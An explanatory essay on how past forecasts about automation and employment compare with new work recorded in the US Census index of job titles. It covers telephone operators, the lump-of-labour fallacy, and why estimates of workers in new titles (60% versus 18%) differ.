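# How well past forecasts anticipated the new jobs automation would create

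## What a forecast about automation and jobs has to predict

For about a century, economists, engineers, government statisticians and journalists have published forecasts of how machines would affect employment. Some predicted mass unemployment, some projected how many people would work in each occupation, and some named the jobs that would exist in twenty or fifty years. Over roughly the same period, the US Census Bureau has kept a list of job titles, adding new ones as people began to report them. Researchers can use this list to check, decades later, which new kinds of work appeared and how well forecasters anticipated them. This is difficult, mostly because forecasts that sound alike often predict different things.

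### Terms

A task is a single piece of work, such as connecting a telephone call or taking notes. A job title names the set of tasks an employer pays someone to do. An occupation is a group of job titles. Statisticians sort tens of thousands of titles into a few hundred occupations. "Telephone operator" is one of 283 occupations in the census data for 1910 to 1940.

A change can show up at one level, such as job titles, but not at another, such as tasks or occupations. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) gives the example of a doctor who starts hiring a stenographer to take notes. Note-taking is an old task and stenography an old occupation, but "medical stenographer" was a new title in the early twentieth century. It would count as new work, which here means jobs whose titles entered the census index (the Census Bureau's list of titles) after a stated starting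 year.

Automation is the use of technology to do tasks that workers were doing. Augmentation improves or extends what an occupation produces, which can raise demand for its workers. An invention may reduce work in one occupation and create it in another. For example, the automatic telephone exchange replaced operators and created work for the technicians who maintained it.

Displacement is the loss of tasks or jobs that machines take over from people. A displaced worker may soon find another job. Technological unemployment is the narrower idea of unemployment caused by machines replacing labour faster than anyone finds new uses for it. Schneider and Vipond (2023), in *The Past and Future of Work*, point out that most economists now avoid this phrase, which they associate with John Maynard Keynes, and write "labor displacement" instead. The newer phrase sounds more neutral, but it doesn't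 imply unemployment, so a reader who treats the two as synonyms will misread many forecasts.

### Four questions and one sum

A forecast about automation may predict which existing jobs will shrink, how total employment will change, how the mix of occupations will change, or what new kinds of work will appear. These predictions require different knowledge. An engineer who understands a machine and its cost can say a lot about which jobs will shrink. Total employment also depends on population, consumer spending and recessions, which the engineer knows no more about than anyone else. To predict new kinds of work, a forecaster has to guess at products and habits that may not exist yet.

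According to Schneider and Vipond, most discussions of the future of work start with an estimate of how many jobs are at risk of automation. By itself, that estimate covers only shrinking jobs.

A simple identity connects the questions:

change in total employment = employment in new work + (gains in old work − losses in old work)

"Old" covers every title on the list in the starting year. The identity holds by definition, since everyone with a job at the end of the period has either an old title or a new one. It works best when one sorts jobs by title rather than by occupation, because a new title, such as medical stenographer, often falls within an old occupation.

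In a hypothetical economy of 1,000 workers, 200 are filing clerks. A forecaster predicts that a machine will cut the number of clerks to 50 within ten years, and is exactly right.

| Invented example | Start | Ten years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing clerks | 200 | 50 | −150 |
| All other old work | 800 | 890 | +90 |
| New work | 0 | 100 | +100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,040 | +40 |

If the forecaster then predicted that employment would fall to 850, the prediction would be 190 jobs too low, even though the forecaster had made no mistake about the machine. A rival who expected little change and added 4% for growth would get the total right, but would miss the loss of three in four clerks and the new work that now occupies nearly one person in ten. Economists call the separate counts of jobs created and jobs lost (here 190 and 150) gross change, and the difference between them (here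 40) net change. Anyone scoring a forecast needs to know which of the two it predicted.

Forecasting unemployment also requires predicting how many people will want work. Suppose that number rises from 1,050 to 1,150 while employment rises from 1,000 to 1,040. The number of unemployed people then rises from 50 to 110, even though employment has grown. Whether any of this is technological unemployment depends on why those 110 people could not find jobs, which can't be determined from the totals.

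### The telephone operators

Few real cases are as simple as the filing clerks, but the mechanisation of American telephone exchanges comes close. In the early 1900s an operator connected each call by hand, plugging wires into a switchboard. By 1920 AT&T, which dominated the industry, was the largest employer in the United States, and about 4% of young, white, American-born working women were operators. The work grew faster than the number of subscribers, because each new subscriber could exchange calls with everyone already on the network. The number of possible connections therefore rose roughly with the square of the number of subscribers. From the late 1910s AT&T's operating companies began replacing manual switching with dial telephones and automatic equipment. They usually converted a smaller city all at once, in a changeover that took minutes.

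In a 1917 memorandum, AT&T's engineers projected that automatic switching equipment would cut the number of operators in large cities by up to 80%. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) reports that local operator employment fell by 50 to 80% within a decade of a city's changeover. That figure comes from Feigenbaum and Gross, whose estimate covers only white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 in cities of up to 100,000 people, though a separate analysis of larger cities gave similar results. The memorandum predicted which jobs would shrink about as well as such forecasts can.

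Automation's effect on telephone operators was hard to see in the national count. The United States had about 140,000 operators in 1920, 205,000 in 1930 and 194,000 in 1940, when 60% of the telephones in AT&T's system were on dial. The network kept growing, long-distance and emergency calls still needed a person, and hotels, hospitals and large firms hired operators for their own switchboards. But the makeup of the workforce changed, with young, white, American-born women falling from 69% of the operators at telephone companies in 1920 to 28% in 1940.

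Feigenbaum and Gross then studied what happened to the women affected, and found sharply different outcomes for those who already had the job and those who might have taken it later. They traced existing operators through family trees on a genealogy website, because women who changed their surname at marriage are otherwise very hard to follow between censuses. They compared operators in cities that changed over with operators in cities that did not, and with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods. Ten years later, operators who had been over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working. Operators of all ages who were still working were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation.

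A Women's Bureau survey from 1933 covered 78 telephone operators who had lost their jobs in two cities. A year later, 18 were back with the telephone company and 33 had work in other industries, in places such as shops, offices, factories and restaurants. The other 27 were in neither group. Many of those who found work had first spent time unemployed, and they earned less than before.

Young women who reached working age after the changeover did better. The share of them in work changed by only an estimated 0.03 percentage points, even though the lost operator jobs equaled 0.66% of the whole age group. This estimate is not very precise, because the data can rule out a fall in employment as large as the loss of operator jobs only at slightly worse than the 10% significance level, which is weaker than economists normally like. But other jobs grew by about as much as operator jobs shrank. Among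 young women with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points and the share in typing and secretarial work by 0.5. The youngest mostly went into restaurants, which paid less.

Some of this growth looks like new work. Most of the extra secretarial jobs were in local industries that had not employed secretaries or typists before. Feigenbaum and Gross interpret this as employers finding new uses for workers the telephone company no longer wanted. They base this interpretation partly on ruling out other explanations, and they did not find the same pattern for waitresses.

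In cities that suffered the worst early collapse of the Great Depression, employment among young women did fall after a changeover. The machine was the same everywhere, and the engineers' forecast about it was correct, but how many young women had jobs afterwards depended on the local economy, which the forecast did not cover.

### The lump of labour

Many people who worry about machines conclude from the jobs lost that the total number of jobs will fall. Economists dismiss this reasoning as the lump of labour fallacy. The British economist David Schloss coined "the theory of the Lump of Labour" in 1891, mainly in reference to workers' attitudes to piecework pay.

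Schloss's *Methods of Industrial Remuneration* (third edition, 1898) describes a dockyard worker who made washers on a boring machine. He made about twice as many when paid by the piece as he had on day wages, and he felt guilty about it, saying "I am taking away the work of another man." Schloss thought this guilt came from the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work to go round, however efficiently people do it. He argued mostly by analogy that if working slowly creates jobs, so does working with bad tools, and farmers should replace steam ploughs with wooden ones and eventually scratch the ground with their fingers.

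Autor and colleagues explain the reasoning that economists came to rely on. When workers produce more per hour, people can afford more. Consumers always want more of something, so there is no limit to demand for goods or for the labour that makes them.

*As Common as Ditchwater*, a post on the economics blog Angry Bear, calls the theory Schloss attributed to workers a caricature born of class condescension. That seems partly fair, but Schloss also recorded more practical motives. Unemployed members drained a union's funds, and desperate men might accept lower pay and drag down everyone's wages. Workers could have both worries when jobs were scarce without believing that the amount of work was fixed.

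In 1917 the labour economist Robert Hoxie granted that the economists were right about society as a whole and in the long run, but objected that the workers concerned are affected as particular groups and in the short run (reproduced in Angry Bear's *Hoxie on “Fixed Group Demand Theory” (the “lump of labor”)*, 2017). Philip Wicksteed, who sided with the economists, argued in *The Common Sense of Political Economy* that the lump-of-labour idea kept its appeal because each group of workers gains when society is rich in everything except what that group supplies. The telephone case fits Hoxie's objection fairly well, since the harm fell mainly on women who were already operators, and it was later entrants who found other jobs.

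Another objection, which applies to society as a whole, is that labour demand rises in proportion to productivity only if labour's share of national income stays constant, as Autor and colleagues note. In a new invented example, national income is 100 and workers receive 60% of it, so total pay is 60. If productivity then raises income to 110 while the workers' share falls to 54%, total pay is 59.4. The economy has grown by 10%, but employers spend slightly less on labour, so there is less work unless pay per worker falls. For much of the twentieth century, labour's share was steady enough for economists to ignore this condition. Since the early 2000s it has fallen in many industrial countries, and in the United States by about 6 percentage points, the same drop as in the example.

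The standard argument also assumes that savings from a machine reach customers as lower prices or better service, which leaves them money to spend elsewhere. In the telephone case this mostly did not happen. Feigenbaum and Gross found that companies typically raised their rates when a city switched to dial, and that the new system probably saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone. Cheaper phone calls were therefore probably not what kept young women in work.

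The lump of labour is a fallacy, but rejecting it does not show that employment will hold up after any given invention. Hötte, Somers and Theodorakopoulos (2022), in *Technology and jobs*, reviewed 127 studies of industrialised economies since the 1980s and found more support for effects that create work than for those that remove it. They counted studies rather than jobs, however, and were cautious about concluding that the net effect was positive. Among the studies that measured technology by productivity, the net effects on employment leaned negative. Low-skilled, production and manufacturing workers had lost out.

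Autor and colleagues point out that as farming, textiles and mining shrank, paid work became more varied, in fields including medicine, software, finance, entertainment and personal care. Total employment can't explain this variety. If machines only took tasks away, people should by now be crowded into a narrow range of remaining jobs. Autor and colleagues attribute the variety to new work, the term in the identity that a list of threatened jobs leaves out.

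## How the census records a new occupation

On a census form, people describe their jobs in their own words. The Census Bureau can't tabulate millions of free-text answers, so its clerks assign each answer, or write-in, the code of a detailed occupation, one of the several hundred categories in the published figures. They look up the code in the census index, which typically lists 30,000 to 35,000 job titles and 15,000 to 20,000 kinds of business, with a code for each. Clerks have coded occupations in much the same way since 1900, although the write-ins now come from the American Community Survey, which replaced the long census form after 2000.

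The index is a reference book for clerks. It became a historical record of work only because the Bureau kept revising it as people's answers changed.

### From a write-in to a title

Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) explain in *New Frontiers* that clerks go to their managers once they have seen the same unlisted write-in title several times. The managers add the title to the index, under a detailed occupation, if they think that the job differs enough from those already listed and that enough people do it. "Artificial intelligence specialist" entered the 2000 edition this way, under "Computer scientists and systems analysts".

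According to the 2021 draft of *New Frontiers*, managers don't work to a set number of write-ins, so much depends on what the clerks notice. The draft also explains that a new title leaves almost no trace in the published figures because clerks use it only to find the code, and the Bureau keeps the code. An artificial intelligence specialist presumably counted as some kind of computer scientist before 2000, and still did afterwards. The index can therefore date a new kind of job, but counting the people who do it takes a further step.

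Jeffrey Lin, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, pioneered the use of title lists to measure new work. In *Technological Adaptation, Cities, and New Work* (2009), he explains that counting new detailed occupations, which might seem simpler, is misleading because the Bureau splits and merges them to suit the needs of the census and a growing population. After employment grew in the 1960s, for example, it put lawyers and judges into separate categories, though neither job was new. A title covers only a few similar jobs, so it usually stays the same when the Bureau reorganizes the categories.

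### Comparing editions

The Bureau does not mark newly added titles. It renames old jobs, adds alternative phrasings and drops gendered forms such as "Key boy", so an entry that looks new may be an old job in different words. Researchers have to find the real additions by comparing each edition with the one before.

The 2021 draft of *New Frontiers* describes how the researchers did this. They first standardised the wording, so that "Salesman", "Salesperson" and "Sales work" all became "sales", and "Garbage" and "Rubbish" meant the same thing. They also removed duplicates such as "Manager, Television Station", which the Bureau had printed alongside "Television Station Manager" so that clerks could look up titles faster. A computer program then deleted exact matches and found the three most similar earlier titles for each remaining one, which helped to catch typing errors such as "Mechanotheraplst"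 for "Mechanotherapist". The researchers settled most of the remaining cases by hand, often by searching the whole earlier edition for comparable work. Only about 1,000 cases went through automatically.

To count as new, a title had to add a specialism, a tool or method, or a qualification. "Clinical psychologist" (1950) narrows "Psychologist", "Bookkeeping clerk, machine" (1970) adds a tool, and "Licensed addiction counselor" (2018) adds a licence. "Software applications developer" did not count as new in 2018, because "Software developer" was already on the list and the extra word added nothing. "Inker and opaquer", which joined two existing titles, and "Ad taker", which merged "Classified-ad taker" with "Telephone-ad taker", did not count either. New titles most often added a specialism, by a wide margin, and very few described work that nobody had done before in any form.

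Using these rules, the researchers found 28,315 new titles among the 273,960 they examined for 1940 to 2018. The larger figure seems to count a title once for each edition it appears in, since no single edition is nearly that long. The two figures therefore don't show that only a tenth of today's titles are new.

Some of the rules look loose. "Sitter, exc. Child Care" counted as new in 1980 because the previous edition had only "Sitter". The addition may reflect a wish to separate two kinds of sitter more than a change in the work sitters did.

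### Titles and their dates

Autor and colleagues list example job titles from each edition in two columns, one for titles with a plausible link to new or changing technology and the other for titles that seem to come from changes in taste, income or population.

| Edition | No obvious technological origin | Linked to technology |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | Acrobatic dancer | Automatic welding machine operator |
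| 1950 | Tattooer | Airplane designer |
| 1960 | Pageants director | Textile chemist |
| 1970 | Mental-health counselor | Computer application engineer |
| 1980 | Hypnotherapist | Remotely piloted vehicle controller |
| 1990 | Conference planner | Circuit layout designer |
| 2000 | Amusement park worker | Artificial intelligence specialist |
| 2010 | Sommelier | Wind turbine technician |
| 2018 | Drama therapist | Cybersecurity analyst |

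The year refers to the edition, which covers titles that clerks had recorded since the previous one. The 1950 edition, for example, contains the titles added from 1940 to 1949.

Titles with no obvious technological origin matter when checking forecasts, because a forecaster could understand every machine of the age and still have no reason to expect hypnotherapists. For their 2026 paper, Autor and colleagues had a language model label whether each new title plausibly had a technological origin. It put a little over half in the technological group, leaving nearly half outside it, and people who checked a random sample agreed with 95% of the labels. The line between the groups is blurry, since cheap air travel helped create work for conference planners, for example, and a label based only on the title would miss that.

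### What a date means

In the 1900 census, Orville and Wilbur Wright each gave their occupation as "Merchant, bicycle". They flew in 1903, and in the 1910 census both gave "Inventor, aeroplane". "Airplane designer" did not enter the index until the 1950 edition. A title is added once enough people hold the job for the Bureau to recognise it, according to MIT News' *Most work is new work*. The recognition lag is the time between the first people doing a job and its title entering the index.

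A job that spreads quickly can get a census title in under ten years, while one that stays rare may not get one for decades. "Web designer" was in the 2000 edition, and Lin notes that the World Wide Web dates from 1991 and Mosaic, the first graphical browser, from 1993. American restaurants had sommeliers long before 2010, but too few to need an entry more specific than restaurant server. Amusement parks were about a century old when "Amusement park worker" appeared.

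Part of the lag comes from how the Census Bureau updates its index. Updates were minimal in 1990 and 2010, which Autor and colleagues attribute to the Bureau's administrative priorities, not a slowdown in new work. Their 2026 paper merges the 1990 titles with those of 2000, and the 2010 titles with those of 2018, so a job that became common in 1985 could easily be dated 2000. The latest update they could use was from 2018, so their data do not include any title that emerged between 2019 and 2023.

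The number of additions depends on how much effort the Bureau put into revising the list, so the index is a poor guide to whether new work is arriving faster or slower than it used to. The 2021 draft acknowledges this and mostly compares occupations within the same decade. These comparisons are safer because they require only that the Bureau did not favour particular occupations when it updated the list.

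The lag also affects how to score a forecast, because the index can test only whether a forecaster foresaw a job becoming common. By that measure, a 1945 prediction that the United States would soon have airplane designers would count as an excellent forecast, confirmed five years later, even though people had been designing airplanes since the Wrights, about forty years earlier. Predicting that a job will become common is arguably more useful than being the first to imagine it, but it is also easier.

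### Checking the dates against books

No other American source records new titles over the same eighty years, so Autor and colleagues checked the titles' dates against books. They used Google's Ngram Viewer, which shows how often a word or phrase appears in digitised books each year, to look up new and older job titles for every year from 1940 to 2018. They divided the count for each title by the total number of phrases of the same length, because a three-word title is bound to be rarer than a one-word title.

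In each group of new titles, the median title entered the index either in about the decade when its use in books peaked or in the decade before. The same pattern held separately for blue-collar work, professional and information work, personal services and business services. Titles typically lost 20 to 50% of their peak frequency in the three to five decades after entering the index.

New titles tend to enter the Census Bureau's index close to their peak use in print, which is good evidence that the dates when they are added are not arbitrary. Autor and colleagues also conclude that the index is somewhat conservative. This fits the lag in recognizing new occupations, since a title close to its peak has usually been in use for a while.

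The test is less useful for judging whether the index is complete. It starts from titles that are in the index, so it can't detect jobs that the Bureau never added. The researchers also had to leave out titles that they could not match in the books. And books reflect what people write about, which may be very different from the work they do. Hypnotherapists, for example, probably appear in novels more often than polymerization kettle operators, a title on Lin's list for 2000.

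### The Dictionary of Occupational Titles

The US Department of Labor compiled a separate list, the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, which also described the main duties of each job. Its successor is an online database called O\*NET. Lin compared the *Dictionary*'s editions of 1965, 1977 and 1991, and then the census lists of 1990 and 2000.

To identify new titles in the *Dictionary*, Lin used conversion tables published by the Department, which separated new definitions from jobs it had only renamed or recoded. For 1991, these tables eliminated 310 titles that would otherwise have looked new.

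| Source | Compared with | All titles | New titles | Share new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dictionary*, 1977 | 1965 | 12,695 | 1,152 | 9.1% |
| *Dictionary*, 1991 | 1977 | 12,741 | 830 | 6.5% |
| Census index, 2000 | 1990 | 30,900 | 840 | 2.7% |

Lin warns against direct comparisons over time, so the apparent decline in the last column may not be real. The sources and the methods for identifying new titles differ, and the gaps between editions range from 10 to 14 years.

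Lin also made a second list for 2000 from internal census records, in which Bureau staff had marked new titles and noted the reasons for changes. This list had 814 titles, close to the 840 found by comparing editions. The similar totals suggest that comparing editions gives about the right number, though the two lists may not contain the same titles.

A similar check for 1991 was less reassuring. The Department had reviewed the *Dictionary* several times between editions, and the 1991 introduction indicated that titles from the last review were the most likely to describe work that had appeared in the 1980s. Only 89 of the 830 new titles came from that review. Many of the others could be older jobs that the Department was slow to write up, so the *Dictionary* too may list jobs long after they first appear.

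Lin's 840 is also far below the *New Frontiers* average of about 3,100 new titles per edition. The comparison is rough because the number of additions varied so much between editions, but the gap is large enough to suggest that totals depend heavily on the counting rules. Lin has put the title lists online, so readers can check individual titles.

### Limits of the record

The index records new job titles much better than it records the loss of old ones. The Bureau does not systematically remove titles that may be extinct, because someone might still write one on a form and a clerk would need to code it. Autor and colleagues therefore warn against using the index to measure which jobs have disappeared. Some titles have evidently been dropped, since Lin puts the list at about 25,000 titles in 1950 and 31,000 in 2000, a small rise next to the 28,315 additions that the *New Frontiers* team counted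 between 1940 and 2018. But the Bureau may have reworded an old title or merged it with another, so its absence is weak evidence that the job has disappeared. The index can therefore help estimate the new work that offsets losses in old work, but evidence on the losses has to come from employment figures, as it did for the telephone operators.

Existing work can also look new when the census lists it under more specific titles. The detailed occupation for car mechanics contained 84 titles in 1940, and its nearest equivalent in 2018 contained 134. Some of the additions clearly followed new technology, such as "Hybrid car mechanic" and "Fuel injection servicer". But the number of brake repair titles also rose, from four to nine, though cars already had brakes in 1940. The titles alone don't show whether brakes became complicated enough to support more specialists or the Bureau just began listing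 the same work in more detail.

Autor and colleagues deliberately count specialisation as new work, because a niche that grows large enough to support full-time specialists creates demand for skills that few people had before. They see fingernail technicians, who entered the index in 2000, as an example. This approach seems right for studying the demand for labour. It is less satisfactory for judging forecasters, since most people who try to name the jobs of the future are not trying to predict new specialties within existing trades such as brake repair.

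Some new work must also go unrecorded, though nobody knows how much, because a specialist may give only a general job description on the form. If a clinical psychologist writes only "psychologist", a clerk who finds that title in the index has no reason to alert a manager.

All of this evidence is American, and in March 2026 Autor and colleagues wrote that researchers had so far measured the emergence of new work only in the United States. Economists have studied how tasks changed within occupations elsewhere, as Alexandra Spitz-Oener did for West Germany in 2006, but they usually looked at whole occupations and did not identify new jobs inside them. Other countries do have lists of job titles, such as the index of tens of thousands that Britain's Office for National Statistics publishes for coding survey answers. To measure new work from such lists, researchers would need old editions covering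 a long period, and preferably notes on which changes were only renamings. For now, anyone checking a forecast about work in Britain or Germany against dated titles has to use the American ones, which may reflect American tastes, regulation and naming habits as well as technology that all three countries shared.

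## How many people work in occupations that are new

The census index dates each new job title but doesn't record how many people hold it, so for a long time researchers could only estimate how many people did. In 2026 a team published a count based on what people wrote on their forms, and it was far below the estimates.

### Estimating from titles

Lin assumed that the workers in a detailed occupation spread evenly over its titles. This gives the imputed share:

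employment in new work = employment in the detailed occupation × (new titles ÷ all titles)

If a detailed occupation has 200 titles and 10 of them are new, the formula counts 5% of its workers as doing new work. For an occupation with 80,000 workers, that is 4,000 people, regardless of how many actually hold the ten new titles. Adding up the results for every occupation and dividing by total employment gives a national figure.

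In Lin's data, most detailed occupations had no new titles, and a few had many. In 2000, for example, 29 of the 30 titles under "Network systems and data communication analysts" were new, including one for people who hosted internet chat rooms. The formula counts nearly everyone in that occupation as doing new work, which can't be far wrong. It also can't be far wrong for occupations with almost no new titles. Larger errors are possible for occupations between these extremes, and more occupations fall there when a researcher covers a longer period.

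| Workers in | New titles are those missing from the list of | Imputed share of workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 1965 | 8.5% |
| 1990 | 1977 | 8.2% |
| 2000 | 1990 | 4.4% |

The lower figure for 2000 doesn't show that new work became rarer in the 1990s. The estimates come from the same title lists, which Lin warns against comparing over time. They are safer for comparing cities or groups of workers in a single year, which is what Lin wanted them for.

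The share of workers in new titles can also differ substantially from the share of titles that are new. In 2000, 2.7% of titles were new, but by the formula 4.4% of workers held them, because new titles tended to be in occupations with many workers per title.

### The 60% estimate

In *New Frontiers*, Autor and colleagues applied the same idea to eight decades and estimated that roughly 60% of American workers in 2018 held job titles that the Bureau had added since 1940. The share was 74% for professionals, the group that had gained the most workers over that period, and 46% for production workers, who had gained fewer than any group except farming and mining.

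This calculation is coarser than Lin's. The census had about 250 detailed occupations in 1940 and about 500 in 2018, and the Bureau kept merging and splitting them, so following all of them across the whole period would mean losing a lot of detail. For the 60% figure, the researchers used twelve broad groups, such as professionals, managers and production workers, and assumed that the workers in each group were spread evenly across its titles.

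They also adjusted for titles that had left the list. For example, a hypothetical group that had 1,000 titles in 1940, gained 1,200 and had 1,500 in 2018 must have lost 700. Autor and colleagues add the lost titles back before dividing, which gives 1,200 ÷ (1,500 + 700), or 55%. Without this step, the result would be 80%. The denominator always equals the 1940 titles plus all titles added since, here 1,000 + 1,200.

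As a result, a title can count towards new work in 2018 long after the job has disappeared. Since 1940 the Bureau has added 178 titles for office machine operators, including "Univac operator" in 1960, for people who ran an early make of computer. Presumably nobody did this for a living in 2018, but the formula assigns the title as many workers as any other in its group. It does the same for obsolete titles from before 1940, so the errors partly cancel out, though there is no way to tell by how much.

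Autor and colleagues describe the estimates as approximate, since the Bureau doesn't publish the number of people in each title.

### Do workers spread evenly?

Lin tested the assumption on a special version of the April 1971 Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey of employment. It gave most workers a title from the *Dictionary* as well as an occupation code. Occupations with a larger share of new titles did have a larger share of their workers in those titles. Within occupations, new titles had more workers on average than old ones, so if anything the formula would understate new work.

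This evidence is reassuring but rather thin. The new titles came from the 1977 edition of the *Dictionary*, published six years after the survey. About 11.5% of the sampled workers had no 1977 title, and only 3,885 of the 12,695 titles appeared in the sample. Most of the new titles had few or no workers, so a small number of popular ones must have raised the average. Lin accepts that this case may be hard to generalise from.

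A later test gave evidence for the opposite. Researchers can access the write-ins from the 1940 census, and Autor and colleagues matched nearly all of them to titles in the index. About 65% of workers had written a title exactly as the index listed it under their occupation. For the others, a language model picked the closest title.

In 1940, only 2.6% of workers held titles that had entered the index since 1930. An occupation with 10% new titles had about 3.6% of its workers in them, rather than the 10% expected if workers were spread evenly across titles. Across 225 detailed occupations, the line relating the share of workers in new titles to the share of titles that were new had a slope of 0.366, where an even spread would give 1.

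The formula did better at ranking occupations. When the researchers replaced each share with its rank, the slope rose to 0.845. Occupations with no new titles, which necessarily rank last on both measures, account for part of that, and without them the slope was 0.632. The imputed share therefore shows fairly well which occupations had the most new work, but it is a poor estimate of how much they had.

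Autor and colleagues think that 0.366 is too low. Specialists may report a general title, but generalists are unlikely to report a specialised one. New titles were also harder to match, probably because they are more specific. Both points seem right, but if workers had in fact spread evenly, these problems must have hidden nearly two in every three people doing new work.

The 1940 test deserves more weight than the 1971 one because it covers the whole country and uses the census index itself. Its limitation is that all the new titles in it were at most about ten years old. The formula treats a new title as fully staffed from the day it enters the index, but employment probably builds up over time and may later fade.

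### Counting people directly

Write-ins from recent surveys are confidential, but Autor and colleagues got access to them for their 2026 paper. They used American Community Survey data from 2011 and from 2014 to 2023, covering about 18.4 million workers aged 16 to 64.

They first corrected the spelling in each answer and removed punctuation. A program then compared the answer with the titles listed under the same occupation, scoring each pair from 0 to 1 by how many three-character strings the two shared. For instance, "wind turbine tech" would score highly against "wind turbine technician". The program gave each worker the title with the highest score. If that title was new but scored below 0.5, the researchers counted the worker as doing old work, because they expected old work to be more common and wanted to avoid false matches.

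They also stopped treating some catch-all titles as new. For example, the Bureau added "Computer consultant, n.e.c. or n.s." ("not elsewhere classified" or "not specified") in 2000. Nobody writes those abbreviations on a form, and without them the title would match anyone who wrote "computer consultant".

By this count, 18.3% of workers in 2011–2023 held titles introduced since 1970.

The same paper covers 1950, using that year's census forms. For these, the researchers could use a language model that compares phrases by meaning instead of spelling, and they set a stricter threshold of 0.7. They found that 7.2% of workers held titles introduced since 1930.

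Autor and colleagues caution against concluding that new work has arrived at a constant pace, since employment in new titles is unlikely to grow in a straight line. The matching methods and the Bureau's efforts to update the index also differed between the two periods. They do mention that the two shares are nearly proportional to the time covered. The recent period covers about five decades of new titles and the earlier one covers two, and multiplying 7.2% by 2.5 gives 18.0%, almost exactly the recent figure.

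### Why the answers are so far apart

The 60% figure covers titles added since 1940 and comes from counting titles, while the 18% figure covers titles added since 1970 and comes from counting people. Because the starting dates and methods differ, comparing the figures directly would suggest a much bigger disagreement than there is.

An appendix to the 2026 paper gives an imputed share of 32.8% for titles introduced since 1970, against 18.3% in the direct count. Roughly speaking, moving the starting date from 1940 to 1970 lowers the estimate from 60% to 33%, and counting people instead of titles lowers it further to 18%.

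| Broad group | Imputed share in titles new since 1970 | Direct count, 2011–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 44.9% | 7.3% |
| Transportation | 25.1% | 7.2% |
| Clerical and administrative | 31.9% | 15.4% |
| Production | 29.3% | 14.8% |
| Professionals | 33.0% | 18.3% |
| Managers | 29.8% | 20.9% |
| Technicians | 38.6% | 39.4% |
| Health services | 43.0% | 53.7% |
| All workers (including groups not shown) | 32.8% | 18.3% |

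The formula's estimate is almost exactly right for technicians but far too high for sales, probably because the index has gained many specialised sales titles while most shop workers still describe their jobs in general terms. The estimate is too low for health services, so the new titles there must have more workers on average than the old ones.

Autor and colleagues report that the two methods agree well on each group's share of all new work, with a correlation of 0.91, but much less well on the share of each group's workers who do new work, with a correlation of 0.51. Group size raises the first correlation, because a large group will have a large share of new work by either method.

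The direct count is probably closer to the truth, though it may be somewhat low. Like the 1940 test, it misses specialists who describe themselves in general terms. It also misses titles that emerged after 2018, and the researchers chose their thresholds to be cautious.

Nobody has directly counted the people working in occupations with titles introduced since 1940. The Bureau revised its occupation codes so heavily between 1970 and 1980 that the researchers could not match recent write-ins to new titles from 1970 or earlier. The share must be at least 18%, since a title that is new since 1970 is also new since 1940. If the formula overstates the longer period in the same proportion as the shorter one, the 60% estimate would shrink to about a third, though this is a rough guess. Titles from the 1950s have had much longer to gain workers, which would make the true figure higher, but some have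 also had time to disappear. Most Americans may do work that is new since 1940, but this evidence doesn't establish it.

### The changing make-up of new work

In the imputed figures, new work between 1940 and 1980 appeared in much the same kinds of occupation as existing work. After 1980, far less of it appeared in middle-paid production, construction, transport and office jobs. New professional work replaced it for workers with a college education. For those without one, Autor and colleagues found that the replacement was mostly new work in low-paid personal and health services, along with a little professional work.

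The direct counts allow a partial check, because they show where people doing new work were in 1950 and where they are now.

| Broad group | New work, 1950 | All work, 1950 | New work, 2011–2023 | All work, 2011–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 26.1% | 28.4% | 6.1% | 7.6% |
| Clerical and administrative | 15.7% | 15.1% | 11.7% | 13.9% |
| Professionals | 7.4% | 6.4% | 22.8% | 22.8% |
| Managers | 8.0% | 7.2% | 17.8% | 15.6% |
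| Technicians | 1.2% | 1.7% | 12.3% | 5.7% |
| Health services | 2.4% | 0.4% | 9.6% | 3.3% |
| Personal services | 9.8% | 6.8% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

New work has clearly moved from factories and offices to professional and managerial jobs, but most of that shift mirrors a change in employment as a whole. Professionals, for example, make up 22.8% of both people in new work and all workers. Only technicians and health services have a much larger share of new work than of total employment. The direct figures also give less support to a shift towards personal services, whose share of new work was smaller in 2011–2023 than in 1950. Among workers with less than four years of college, though, Autor and colleagues found that health and personal services together now account for more new work than production and clerical jobs do.

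New work has also shifted towards more educated people. Lin estimates that high school graduates were somewhat more likely to do it in 1980, but that college graduates were much more likely to in 1990 and 2000. In the direct count for 2011–2023, workers with advanced degrees were 2.9 percentage points more likely than high school graduates to hold a new title, even among people of similar backgrounds in the same detailed occupation, industry and county.

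Technology accounts for a smaller share of new work than of new job titles. A language model classified 55% of the new titles from 1940 to 2018 as linked to technology. But only about 6% of workers in 2011–2023 held a technology-linked title introduced since 1970, which is a third of everyone in new work, compared with 46% in 1950. The periods don't match exactly, but there seem to be many new technical titles, often held by few people.

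### The 60% figure in public argument

Outside economics, people have mostly repeated the 60% figure without describing the method behind it. *BofA throws cold water on AI apocalypse panic* (Lichtenberg, 2026), an article in Fortune, covers a study that Bank of America published on 28 April. The bank's economists argued against what they called the "Armageddon narrative" about artificial intelligence (AI). Their central point was that 60% of the jobs in the United States today did not exist in 1940. They gave data scientists, social media managers and cloud developers as examples of jobs that barely existed 20 years ago.

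The Bank of America Institute's *Adaptability is the new job security* (2026), a public summary of the bank's research, argues that rising productivity has not historically reduced the demand for labour unless overall demand was fixed. It also warns that AI agents able to carry out a chain of tasks with little supervision could be more disruptive than earlier tools. The bank's favourite example is the bank teller. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and the number of tellers grew. Lichtenberg counters with the essayist David Oks's point that teller employment has collapsed since customers began banking by phone.

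The sentence about 1940 presents a rough estimate as fact and treats titles missing from a list as jobs that did not exist. Most new titles are specialised versions of old ones. The 25 titles that dentists have gained since 1940 include "Endodontist" (1970), "Pediatric orthodontist" (2018) and "Invisible braces orthodontist" (2018). A dentist from 1940 would be surprised by the equipment and the plastic braces, but would recognise the work as dentistry. A "Psychiatric secretary", a title added in 1960, is a secretary in a psychiatric office. So even if the 60% figure were exactly right, it would not mean that 60% of Americans do something unlike anything people did in 1940.

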